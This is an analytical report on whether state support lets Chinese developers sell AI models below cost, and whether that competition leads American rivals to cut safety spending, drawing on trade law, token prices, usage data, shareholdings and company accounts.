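# How state-subsidized cheap AI models change the safety incentives of competing developers

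## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and businesses typically pay for them by usage. Since early 2025, a group of developers, most of them Chinese, have sold capable models for much less than the leading American companies charge, or have released them online as free downloads. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models and price their best products far below those of competitors elsewhere. Chinese public bodies support some of these labs, to very different degrees.

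One worry about this is that it makes AI less safe. On this view, American companies that compete with state-backed rivals will put less effort into finding and fixing dangers in their own models, and will release those models sooner. That may be right. But it is several claims at once, and they form a chain:

1. A state supports a developer.
2. The developer sells its models below cost.
3. Rivals lose revenue, or lose some of their lead in capability.
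4. Those rivals then spend less on safety, or release models sooner.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Some developers of cheap models may have received little government support. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab behind several of the cheapest models, grew out of a hedge fund. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that government support played a substantial part in the rise of freely downloadable Chinese models but was not the only cause of their success. A developer with substantial state support may still charge more than its costs if cheap power and efficient engineering keep those costs low. Rivals may lose little if customers use the cheap model for work they would never have bought at American prices. A rival that does lose money can cut its marketing budget instead of its safety team.

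Someone who thinks each of the four links is 70% likely, given the links before it, should put the whole chain at about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That figure applies only to the full chain, which includes the subsidy. If a model is cheap for reasons unrelated to government, its rivals face the same pressure, so the safety concern still applies.

### How a cheap rival could affect safety

Safety spending means the staff, computing power and testing time that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, and any release delay for that purpose. Delay is included because it is often expensive. A company that holds back a finished model for six weeks of tests loses the sales it would have made in that time.

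A cheap rival could change that spending through four channels. The first is revenue, because lower sales or a lower valuation from investors leave a company less money for safety work. The second is lead time, because a developer one month ahead of its rivals has much less spare time for testing than one a year ahead. The third is futility. If people can freely download a similar model that has no safeguards, a company's own safeguards prevent less harm, so it has less reason to pay for them. The fourth is quality, which could instead increase safety spending, because a company that cannot match a rival's price may try to sell what the cheap model lacks, and that could include safety.

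The channels depend on different kinds of rival. A model well behind the best can take revenue from routine work without shortening anyone's lead, while a model close to the best shortens the lead whatever its price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, from July 2026, gives an example of each. An investor predicted that freely available models would eventually handle 95% of business queries, which would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers then preparing to go public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. The release suggested that a developer should not plan its testing around a fixed lead, although it did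 not prove Amodei wrong, because those benchmarks do not measure the cyber capabilities he was describing.

### What developers sell, and what it costs them

To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text through specialized chips and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it performs well. Serving is running the finished model for users. "Below cost" can mean below the cost of serving alone or below the full cost, which also includes a share of research, training, staff and overheads. A price can easily cover the serving cost but not the full cost.

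Most business customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. The seller charges by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) equated a million tokens with about 750,000 words.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run under a licence. A company with its own chips can use the model without paying the developer, and a cloud provider can rent it out at a price it sets. This complicates the claim that exporters are using predatory pricing. MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy* noted that Chinese developers often earn nothing directly from their overseas traffic, because the platforms that host the models take the profits. When an American cloud provider sells access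 to a Chinese model at a low price to an American customer, it is unclear who, if anyone, is selling below cost.

### Subsidy, dumping and injury

In trade law, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a public body that gives the recipient a benefit it could not get on market terms. Dumping is exporting at a price below the home-market price, or below cost plus a normal profit. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

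A developer that charges $6 per million tokens at home and $4 abroad is dumping, even if no government has ever helped it. If it charges $4 everywhere, and that covers its costs and a normal profit only because a city government lets it use a data center for free, it is subsidized but not dumping. If $4 is well below its full cost and private investors make up the difference, it is pricing below cost without a subsidy, as many American start-ups have done.

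The definition of a subsidy applies to any government. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed five firms that South Korea had named as national champions and assigned to produce competitive domestic models. These firms would count as subsidized if they received public money or free computing power, but not merely because they were named national champions.

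Before acting against subsidized imports, a government normally has to show that they caused injury, meaning material harm to its own producers of a similar product, such as lost sales or falling prices. It can then impose a countervailing duty, an import tax set to offset the foreign subsidy. The equivalent for dumping is an anti-dumping duty. Nothing in this procedure concerns safety. Producers may test their products as carefully as before or less carefully, whether or not they have suffered injury.

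### The price gap in late 2026

The size of the price gap depends on which models one compares. The table gives list prices for output, the text a model writes. The July figures predate the August 2026 price cuts. The price for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash comes from Fortune (2026).

| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $50.00 | July 2026 | Gordon |
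| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | $20.00 | Autumn 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | $15.00 | July 2026 | Gordon |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | $10.00 | Autumn 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | $4.40 | July 2026 | Gordon |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | $0.87 | July 2026 | Gordon |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai (China) | $0.50 | August 2026 | Fortune |

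The price ratio between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 57 to 1. This compares a model at the top of the market with one that competes mainly on price, so it is a poor measure of what a customer saves by switching to an equally good model.

That requires models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, two pages from an independent testing firm, use the same version of the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Opus 5.5 scored 58 and K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model, scored 55. K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token for both input and output. It cost $2.11 per task, a little over a third of Opus 5.5's $5.98, partly because it wrote fewer tokens.

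So the gap at similar capability is closer to threefold than fiftyfold, and even threefold may overstate the Chinese model's advantage. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of it relies on private test questions or answers. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but K3.1 Pro scored 46, which put it twelve points behind instead of three. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, which is a reason to trust the newer figure more, although the firm also changed some of the tasks.

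A low price per token does not guarantee a low bill, either. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported on a test of office work in which Kimi K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. (It also did the work better.)

### Who uses the cheap models

The most quoted figures on use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one API. Its customers used 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026), six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion, or 9%. Lower-ranked models from any country made up the remaining 38%. A year earlier, only one Chinese model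 was in the top nine. Gordon reported that Chinese models also made up 57% of the tokens that US firms used on the platform in one week of July.

The order reverses when usage is counted in dollars. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) put open-weight models at 78% of tokens in late November, while closed models, which nobody outside the developer can download, still took nearly three-quarters of spending. Those shares imply that a closed-model token cost roughly ten times as much on average. The split between open and closed models does not exactly match the split between Chinese and American ones, since Nvidia publishes open-weight models and Moonshot had not released the weights of K3.1 Pro by late October. But *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article for a Chinese state outlet, reported a similar pattern by model. Claude Opus 5.5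 took 22% of spending on writing software, the largest category, and K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

Rivals can lose token share without losing revenue. OpenRouter found that paid spending on its platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. If closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of that spending, their revenue there must have risen about sixfold or more in the same months in which they lost most of the token count. It might have risen further without cheap competition, so an assessor needs to compare their actual revenue with what they would have earned without that competition.

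Tokens are also an odd measure of use. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. In October, 99% of agents' tokens were input, much of it earlier work that the model was processing again. The platform is also only part of the market. According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data omit sales through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps, as well as models that companies run on their own machines. The first three probably account for a lot of American revenue, and the last accounts for a lot of Chinese use.

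Hugging Face downloads capture some of that hidden use, but poorly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, or 56% of the total, against 723 million of American ones. Hugging Face reported a Chinese share of 41% for the past year. Figures in The Decoder for 2025, which cover only downloads within a year of a model's creation, put China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. China ranks first in all three counts, but its share varies because the counting rules differ, for instance on models that individual users upload.

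Companies' own download totals warrant more caution. Alibaba said its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). That averages more than 500 million a month, while Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for Qwen in February. Growth and a looser definition of a download could together explain the difference.

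Even a careful count of downloads is a poor measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand pointed out that automated software downloads the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one to the count. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked, and few of those models compete with frontier models. Closed models are not counted. A lead in downloads therefore shows which models people like to build on, but it shows very little about what Anthropic or OpenAI has lost.

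### The order of questions

An assessor should first ask who supports a particular developer and with how much, rather than start with "China", because the answer varies widely between developers. The next question is whether the company sells below serving cost or full cost and, if so, whether public support or private investors cover the shortfall. The assessor should then ask whether rivals have lost revenue or lead time compared with what they would have had without the cheap model. If they have, the assessor can use economic theory to judge which way their safety spending is likely to move, and look at their conduct since cheap models spread to see whether it has moved that way. Steel, solar panels and telecoms equipment offer a further check, because subsidized competition has run for longer in those industries.

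Remedies come last because each one addresses a different link in the causal chain. A countervailing duty requires proof of both a subsidy and an injury. Public funding for competing models addresses rivals' loss of revenue or of their lead. A safety rule that binds every seller requires no finding about subsidies, so an assessor who cannot establish a subsidy from a private Chinese company's accounts can still make progress on safety.

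## How to establish that a developer is subsidized

A government can help an AI company by buying its shares, giving it cash, selling it cheap electricity or becoming its customer. Only some of this is subsidy. The definition in trade law comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* spells out what counts as a financial contribution, and it adds specificity to the two conditions of contribution and benefit. A government can act against another country's support only if it meets all three:

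1. **Financial contribution.** A government or public body provides money (grants, loans or equity), gives up tax it was due, provides goods or services other than general infrastructure, or buys goods.
2. **Benefit.** The terms are better than the market's.
3. **Specificity.** The support goes to certain firms, industries or regions and is not open to the whole economy.

These rules apply to trade in goods, as *The Scope of the SCM Agreement* explains, but access to a model through an API looks more like a service. An assessor can still use the three conditions as a checklist, though a developer that meets all three has not necessarily broken a trade rule.

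Public bodies are often hard to identify. A ministry is one, but China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that invests in AI developers, is a harder case. The WTO's appeals judges defined a public body as an entity that has or exercises governmental authority, so state ownership is not enough. The US trade representative's office has objected to that definition, citing a dissenting judge who thought it flawed and increasingly confusing. Chinese state companies can still meet the definition. In *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime*, Chiang (2018) examined 45 American countervailing duty orders against China and found that the Chinese government directs state firms and banks to supply materials and loans to favored industries. For AI, an assessor should total the support twice, with and without the contributions of state-owned companies.

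### Shares bought with public money

Much Chinese support takes the form of equity. Public bodies set up guidance funds, which invest in industries the government wants to promote. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts these funds' committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024. Very little of that is aid to developers of language models. The figure includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid in. Without infrastructure funds, it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms, a much wider group than the few companies that train large models.

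In January 2025, two ministries set up the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund. This fund is more relevant, but it too covers the whole supply chain, from computing power to robots and self-driving cars. Its two investments in DeepSeek total about 2 billion yuan, or 3% of the fund.

Even money that a public fund has paid to a developer may not be a subsidy, because the fund gets shares in return. Suppose private investors value a company at 100 billion yuan. If the fund pays 1 billion yuan for 1% of the company, it has paid the market price, and there is no subsidy. If it pays 1 billion for 0.5%, which is worth 500 million, the subsidy is the 500 million it overpaid.

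This test assumes that private investors set the price independently of the state, which is doubtful in China. Wang reported that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024, and that private investors tend to follow the government's signals. A price that both state and private investors pay may therefore be higher than it would be without the state. Trade investigators sometimes use prices from other countries instead, but no foreign market sets a price for shares in DeepSeek.

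### Power, computing vouchers and customers

Cheap electricity is easier to classify. Luong found that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills for AI work by up to 50%, which probably meets all three conditions. It is less clear who gains, because a developer that rents computing power benefits only if the cloud provider passes on the saving. Luong also noted that data centers in these regions ran at just 20–30% of capacity. The effect on prices is probably modest. If power were a fifth of the cost of running a model, half-price power would cut that cost by 10%, far too little to explain a price one-third of a competitor's.

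Computing vouchers are the clearest subsidy to developers themselves. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* described vouchers that typically cover 20% to 50% of what start-ups spend to buy or rent computing power for training. Shenzhen, the most generous city, budgeted up to 500 million yuan a year for all companies combined. DeepSeek raised about 200 times that amount from investors in October 2026.

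The Chinese government also subsidizes customers. Luong reported that it helps them pay for API access to models and for model licences. The developer gains from the extra sales and may be able to spread the cost of training over more users, but the subsidy does not by itself give it a reason to charge foreigners less.

Government contracts are the weakest evidence of a subsidy. A contract at the market price gives the seller no benefit under the WTO test, and the agreement mentions government purchases of goods but not of services. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, suggested the share of a firm's revenue from government contracts as one measure of its integration with the state. That is a reasonable measure of dependence, but a company can depend heavily on government customers without being subsidized.

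### Why patient money becomes impatient

Guidance funds can also change how developers behave, even if the funds don't overpay for shares. According to Wang, a national fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private managers usually run, and each layer adds its own demands. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. They often require a company to bring investment back to their area. Private managers want a quick exit, and more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors sell their stake back to the company, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A company can therefore face demands for a return within three to five years, even on money that nominally has 15 to 20 years to earn one.

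A founder in that position has a strong reason to release products on schedule. The founder also has a reason to build what everyone else is building, because officials and private investors crowd into whichever sector the central government has made a priority. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and Wang called many of them nearly identical. Lin found that more than thirty provincial governments were backing rival AI companies, and that Anhui province cited competition with other regions as the reason for its plan. When dozens of companies sell almost the same thing, prices can fall far even if none of them has received much public money. An assessor who looks only for a large subsidy to one firm would miss this effect.

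### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. In early June, Lin wrote that the company was in advanced talks on a funding round that the National AI Industry Investment Fund would lead. The round closed later that month, but the fund did not lead it. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The state fund contributed about 980 million, or 2%.

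To check whether the fund overpaid, we can compare its price with another investor's valuation of DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that a listed luggage maker, whose subsidiary invested indirectly, valued DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan in a regulatory filing. At 350 billion, the fund's 980 million yuan would buy 0.28% of the company. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, a firm that traces corporate ownership, put the state's share in August at 0.28%. So the fund seems to have paid about the same price as the other investors.

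The state fund also got better terms than the other outside investors, who had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, give up their votes and hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The state fund kept its votes. This could give the state some influence, although Liang held 81.6% of the company, but it is a concession by DeepSeek rather than a subsidy to it. The five-year lock-up also means that DeepSeek's private investors committed their money for an unusually long time by Chinese standards.

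State investors played a much larger part in the second round, in October 2026. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), about 27% of it from state investors, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. At the round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state investors' roughly 28 billion yuan would buy nearly 5% of the company.

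Again there is no sign that the state overpaid. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used company registration records to show that China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities invested through the same vehicle as Tencent and CATL. 郑 reported that investors in this vehicle have no votes. It is also not clear that DeepSeek needed the state's money, since its original target was 50 billion yuan and the other investors put in about 77 billion. Some of them may have joined because the state did, which would be a real advantage for DeepSeek but very hard to measure.

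Computing power is a more promising place to look for a subsidy. Lin wrote that DeepSeek had favored state-backed investors that could offer access to computing infrastructure over those with only capital to offer. If a state telecoms company rents chips to DeepSeek below the market rate, that could be a substantial subsidy, but it would not appear in any list of shareholders, so an assessor would need to see the rental contracts.

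### Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba

None of the thirteen direct shareholders in **Moonshot AI**'s Beijing company is a government body, but some are funds and partnerships with state owners. WireScreen traced those owners and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1% of the company. The largest of these stakes was the national pension fund's, at 7.4%. In May 2026, the state-owned China Daily reported that Moonshot's new investors included a Beijing AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and China Mobile (Cheng, 2026).

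That makes Moonshot more state-linked than DeepSeek, at least by ownership. But a pension fund normally invests to earn a return, so its stake is poor evidence of a subsidy. The 18.1% also covers only the Chinese operating company. Foreign investors typically buy into a parent company registered abroad, which Chinese filings do not cover, so the state's share of the whole group could be different.

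**Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to its listing prospectus, government bodies held 4.9% and the university held 3.5%. The founder of **MiniMax**, whose shares carry extra votes, controls the company. Alibaba is its largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%, and WireScreen gave no figure for government ownership. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their accounts should disclose government grants, so the two companies are easier to check than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

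**Alibaba** can pay for its Qwen models out of its shopping and cloud businesses, and money transferred within a private company is not a subsidy. As a large cloud provider, Alibaba may qualify for the provincial power discounts, which is a reason to investigate but does not show that it received them. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. That listing is a national security judgment and has no bearing on whether the company gets public money.

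### The allegation from Congress

The strongest official allegation came in November 2026, in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees' chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses "with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, and subsidized compute". Annex B, about two pages long, covers state support for Chinese AI developers.

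The shareholdings behind the first two items on the chairmen's list are well documented. State funds and state companies own shares in several developers. Whether those investments are subsidies depends on the price paid for the shares, and in DeepSeek's case the price looks normal. Governments also subsidize computing power through vouchers and cheap electricity, but the known amounts are small compared with what the leading developers raise from investors.

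The committees' sources were better suited to other questions than to whether a developer is subsidized. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists those sources as hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from three American companies that use Chinese models. The companies know why they chose a Chinese model and what they pay for it, but they are unlikely to know how its developer is funded. The classified briefings may contain better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

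Other analysts give the state a smaller role. MERICS concluded that chipmakers get the heaviest support, while model developers get much less direct help. That conclusion predates the large state investments of 2026 and needs updating, though those investments were share purchases, not grants. Lin argued that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* pointed to Chinese developers' heavy reliance on designs that use only part of a model for each token, which reduces the computing power needed. These designs would lower prices with or without a subsidy.

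### The same checklist for other governments

Some American support also meets the conditions. Many US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, which is a subsidy in the same sense as cheap power in Gansu. The US chipmaking support program is worth $52.7 billion, and Wang noted that the latest phase of China's main chip fund is roughly the same size. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Like Chinese procurement, these would be subsidies only if the government paid too much. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress has also been considering a bill to promote American open models.

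The EU offers start-ups free time on public supercomputers, which meets the test as clearly as Shenzhen's vouchers do. The French public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral, the leading French developer. An Abu Dhabi government research institute builds the Falcon family of open-weight models, so public support for them is direct. Gulf state funds have also bought shares in American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If China Mobile's stake in DeepSeek counts as a subsidy regardless of the price paid, these stakes do too.

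Wang put the commitments of China's public guidance funds at about twenty times the size of the main US program for public-private investment, but the United States has far more private money. Luong cited estimates that four American technology companies made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, though another estimate put the Chinese total at up to $98 billion. An American developer with backing on that scale can also afford to sell at a loss for years.

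The table separates evidence that the Chinese developers receive support from evidence that the support is a subsidy, because support is often well documented even when the evidence that it is a subsidy is weak.

| Developer | Form of support | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Shares bought by the national AI fund, June 2026 | About 980 million yuan for 0.28% | Strong for the purchase; weak for a subsidy, since the price matches what private investors paid |
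| DeepSeek | Shares bought by state investors, October 2026 | About 28 billion yuan for nearly 5% | Good for the purchase, though the total comes from one news report; weak for a subsidy |
| DeepSeek | Computing power from state-backed investors | Unknown | Weak; one analyst's account of what the company wanted |
| Moonshot AI | Shares held by government bodies through funds | 18.1% of the Beijing company | Good for ownership; weak for a subsidy, since the prices paid are unknown |
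| Z.ai | Shares held by government bodies and Tsinghua University | 4.9% and 3.5% | Strong for ownership; weak for a subsidy |
| MiniMax | No government stake reported | None known | Its published accounts could reveal grants |
| Alibaba | Possible power discounts for its cloud business | Unknown | Weak; it may qualify |
| Start-ups in general | Computing vouchers | 20–50% of computing costs; up to 500 million yuan a year in Shenzhen | Strong for a subsidy; unclear which developers received it |
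| Cloud providers in three provinces | Cheap electricity | Up to 50% off | Strong for a subsidy; unclear how much reaches developers |

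## How to test whether a model is sold below cost

A developer can make money on every token it sells and still lose money on the model. Suppose a company charges $4 for a million tokens that cost $3 to generate, and the model cost $200 million to train. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives that training cost as a rough figure for a leading open-weight model. The company has to sell 200 trillion tokens, about as many as all of OpenRouter's customers use in a week, to recover the training cost alone.

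The first step is to choose a cost measure. A company that prices below serving cost loses money on every sale, and it can keep that up for long only with outside money. Young companies commonly price above serving cost but below full cost, which includes research and training. Growth alone can close that gap, because research and training cost the same however many tokens the company sells, so the full cost per token falls as sales rise.

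### DeepSeek's figures for one day

The best-known evidence on serving cost comes from DeepSeek, which published figures for a single day in late February 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* sets them out. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, and assumed that a chip rents for $2 an hour:

226.75 × 8 × $2 × 24 hours = $87,072

To calculate revenue, DeepSeek priced every token at the rates for R1, its more expensive model. The day's traffic was about 342 billion tokens of cached input (text the system had already processed and could reuse) at $0.14 per million, 266 billion of other input at $0.55, and 168 billion of output at $2.19. The total is about $562,100, which matches DeepSeek's $562,027 apart from rounding.

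DeepSeek called the result a 545% margin, meaning profit as a percentage of cost. Most companies report gross margin, which is profit as a percentage of revenue, and on that basis the figure is about 85%.

Actual revenue was much lower because many of the tokens came from the cheaper V3 model, DeepSeek's website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek did not publish that revenue, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the $87,072.

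The calculation leaves out research, training and staff. It also leaves out the cost of servers when they aren't serving customers. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's explanation that it ran up to 278 servers for customers by day and moved some of them to research and training at night. A company with no other use for those servers would have to pay for all 278 around the clock, which would cost $106,752 a day and reduce its profit to 426% of cost. If chips rented for $4 an hour instead of $2, DeepSeek's own figure would fall to 223%. Neither change turns the theoretical profit into a loss.

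Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running a model only slightly. If a chip and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt, and power costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, an hour of power costs 8 cents. Halving the power price would save 4 cents, or 2% of the $2 hourly rent. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but even at four times the power the saving would be only 8%. A state-backed data center that rented out chips at half price would save DeepSeek $1 an hour per chip, 25 times the 4-cent saving on power.

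### What independent hosts charge

DeepSeek's disclosure is old, and DeepSeek chose what to disclose. For an open-weight model, independent hosts' prices provide a check that does not rely on the developer's own figures. These hosts did not pay to train the model and have little reason to promote it, so they should drop it if they cannot charge enough to cover the cost of running it. If unsubsidized American hosts charge about what the developer charges, the developer's price probably covers its serving cost.

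DeepSeek-V4-Pro currently passes the test, at least at peak rates. *Best DeepSeek V4 Pro API Providers (2026)*, a comparison by DeepInfra, an American host that also sells the model, lists prices for November 16, 2026. DigitalOcean and Baseten, two other American hosts, charged $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, the same as DeepSeek's peak rates. DeepInfra charged $1.30 and $2.60, without a promotional discount.

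The off-peak comparison is closer. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as seven hours a day, Monday to Friday, with rates halved at all other times. Output therefore costs $1.98 for about four-fifths of the week. DeepInfra charges $2.08 to customers who will wait up to ten minutes for spare capacity, so DeepSeek's off-peak output price looks viable. Its off-peak input price of $0.66 is well below the $1.04 DeepInfra charges the same customers, but running chips that would otherwise sit idle adds little cost.

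Price history suggests that hosts do not simply copy DeepSeek's list price, because their prices hardly changed when DeepSeek raised its own in August. Artificial Analysis combines the prices of cached input, new input and output into a single blended price. Before the increase, this was $0.18 per million tokens at DeepSeek, $0.59 at DeepInfra and $0.80 at Baseten. In November it was $0.69 at DeepSeek, $0.59 at DeepInfra and $0.75 at Baseten.

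The old price is therefore the one that may have been below cost. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, an engineering benchmark, estimated that the model costs about $0.30 per million tokens to run on Nvidia's B200 chips at the prices the largest cloud companies pay. The benchmark used eight input tokens for every output token, with no conversation history to reuse. On that mix, DeepSeek's old rates would have brought in about $0.48 per million tokens, which is above the estimated cost. But US export controls limit DeepSeek's access to such chips, and a company that paid twice as much for computing power would have lost money at those rates.

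The cost of a whole task is a better comparison for agents, because they resend so much earlier text. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* measured it at $1.77 on DeepSeek's own service, $1.85 at Nebius, $2.20 at DigitalOcean, $2.98 at DeepInfra and $4.95 at Baseten. DeepInfra had the lowest output price but still cost 68% more than DeepSeek, partly because it charges more than twice as much for cached input. The costs at Nebius and DigitalOcean are close enough to DeepSeek's to suggest that DeepSeek isn't selling below cost, but an assessor who checked only Baseten would have concluded that it was.

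Hosts can sell at a loss too. DeepInfra, for example, recently raised $107 million from investors, which could cover losses. Similar prices at several hosts over several months are therefore much stronger evidence that the price covers costs than a low price at one host. Hosts may also run a compressed version of a model, which is cheaper to run and sometimes performs worse.

The evidence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similar but less certain. Artificial Analysis found the same blended price of $2.31 at Moonshot, Baseten and Databricks. But K3's licence restricts large cloud companies that want to sell access to it, so some hosts may have needed a deal with Moonshot, and their prices may not be fully independent.

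### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

In the published accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax, gross margin is the closest measure of whether prices cover the cost of serving the models, since the cost of sales is mostly computing power. But the measure is inexact. For instance, a company that records the computing power for free trials as a marketing expense will report a higher gross margin.

A company-wide margin is not enough to show whether a model is sold below cost. According to a summary of Z.ai's prospectus by saranormous, the company's gross margin was 56% in 2024 and 50% in the first half of 2025, which suggests it charged well above serving cost. But most of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own machines. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports the API business separately and gives it a margin of −0.4% in the first half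 of 2025, meaning Z.ai sold API access for slightly less than it cost to provide.

A year later the API business had grown from 15% to 87% of revenue, and its margin was 24.6%. Z.ai also said that its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of 2026 and that the cost of generating a token had fallen by 80%. Together, those changes would have raised the API margin from about 19% in 2025 to more than 90%, far above the reported 24.6%. Perhaps most of the improvement came after June, or the cost figure covers only some of Z.ai's traffic. The next set of accounts should show whether either explanation is right.

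MiniMax's gross margin, by contrast, roughly halved between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a gross margin of 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier. But CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives 25.4% for the whole of 2025, which implies about 34% for the second half of that year. As the margin fell, sales shifted towards API access, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models in June 2026. The company as a whole still sells above serving cost, but it does not report a separate margin for its API business.

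Neither company is close to covering its full cost. In the first half of 2026 Z.ai earned 954 million yuan and spent 702 million on cost of sales, 2,131 million on research and development, and 281 million on marketing and administration. Its revenue covered 31% of these costs. If its gross margin and overheads stayed the same, it would need nearly ten times as much revenue to break even, though its revenue grew fivefold in the past year. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development, more than twice its revenue of $117 million, and covered 26% of its full cost.

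### The same test for American developers

An AI developer's net loss is a poor guide to whether it sells a model below cost, because the loss can include large accounting charges unrelated to the price of tokens. MiniMax reported a net loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but asiabits' *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses* attributes $1.6 billion of it to changes in the value of financial instruments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion from Anthropic's listing prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that this loss arose because Anthropic had to revalue notes it had issued as its share price rose, and that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's 2025 loss of $42 billion also included an accounting charge of $34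 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

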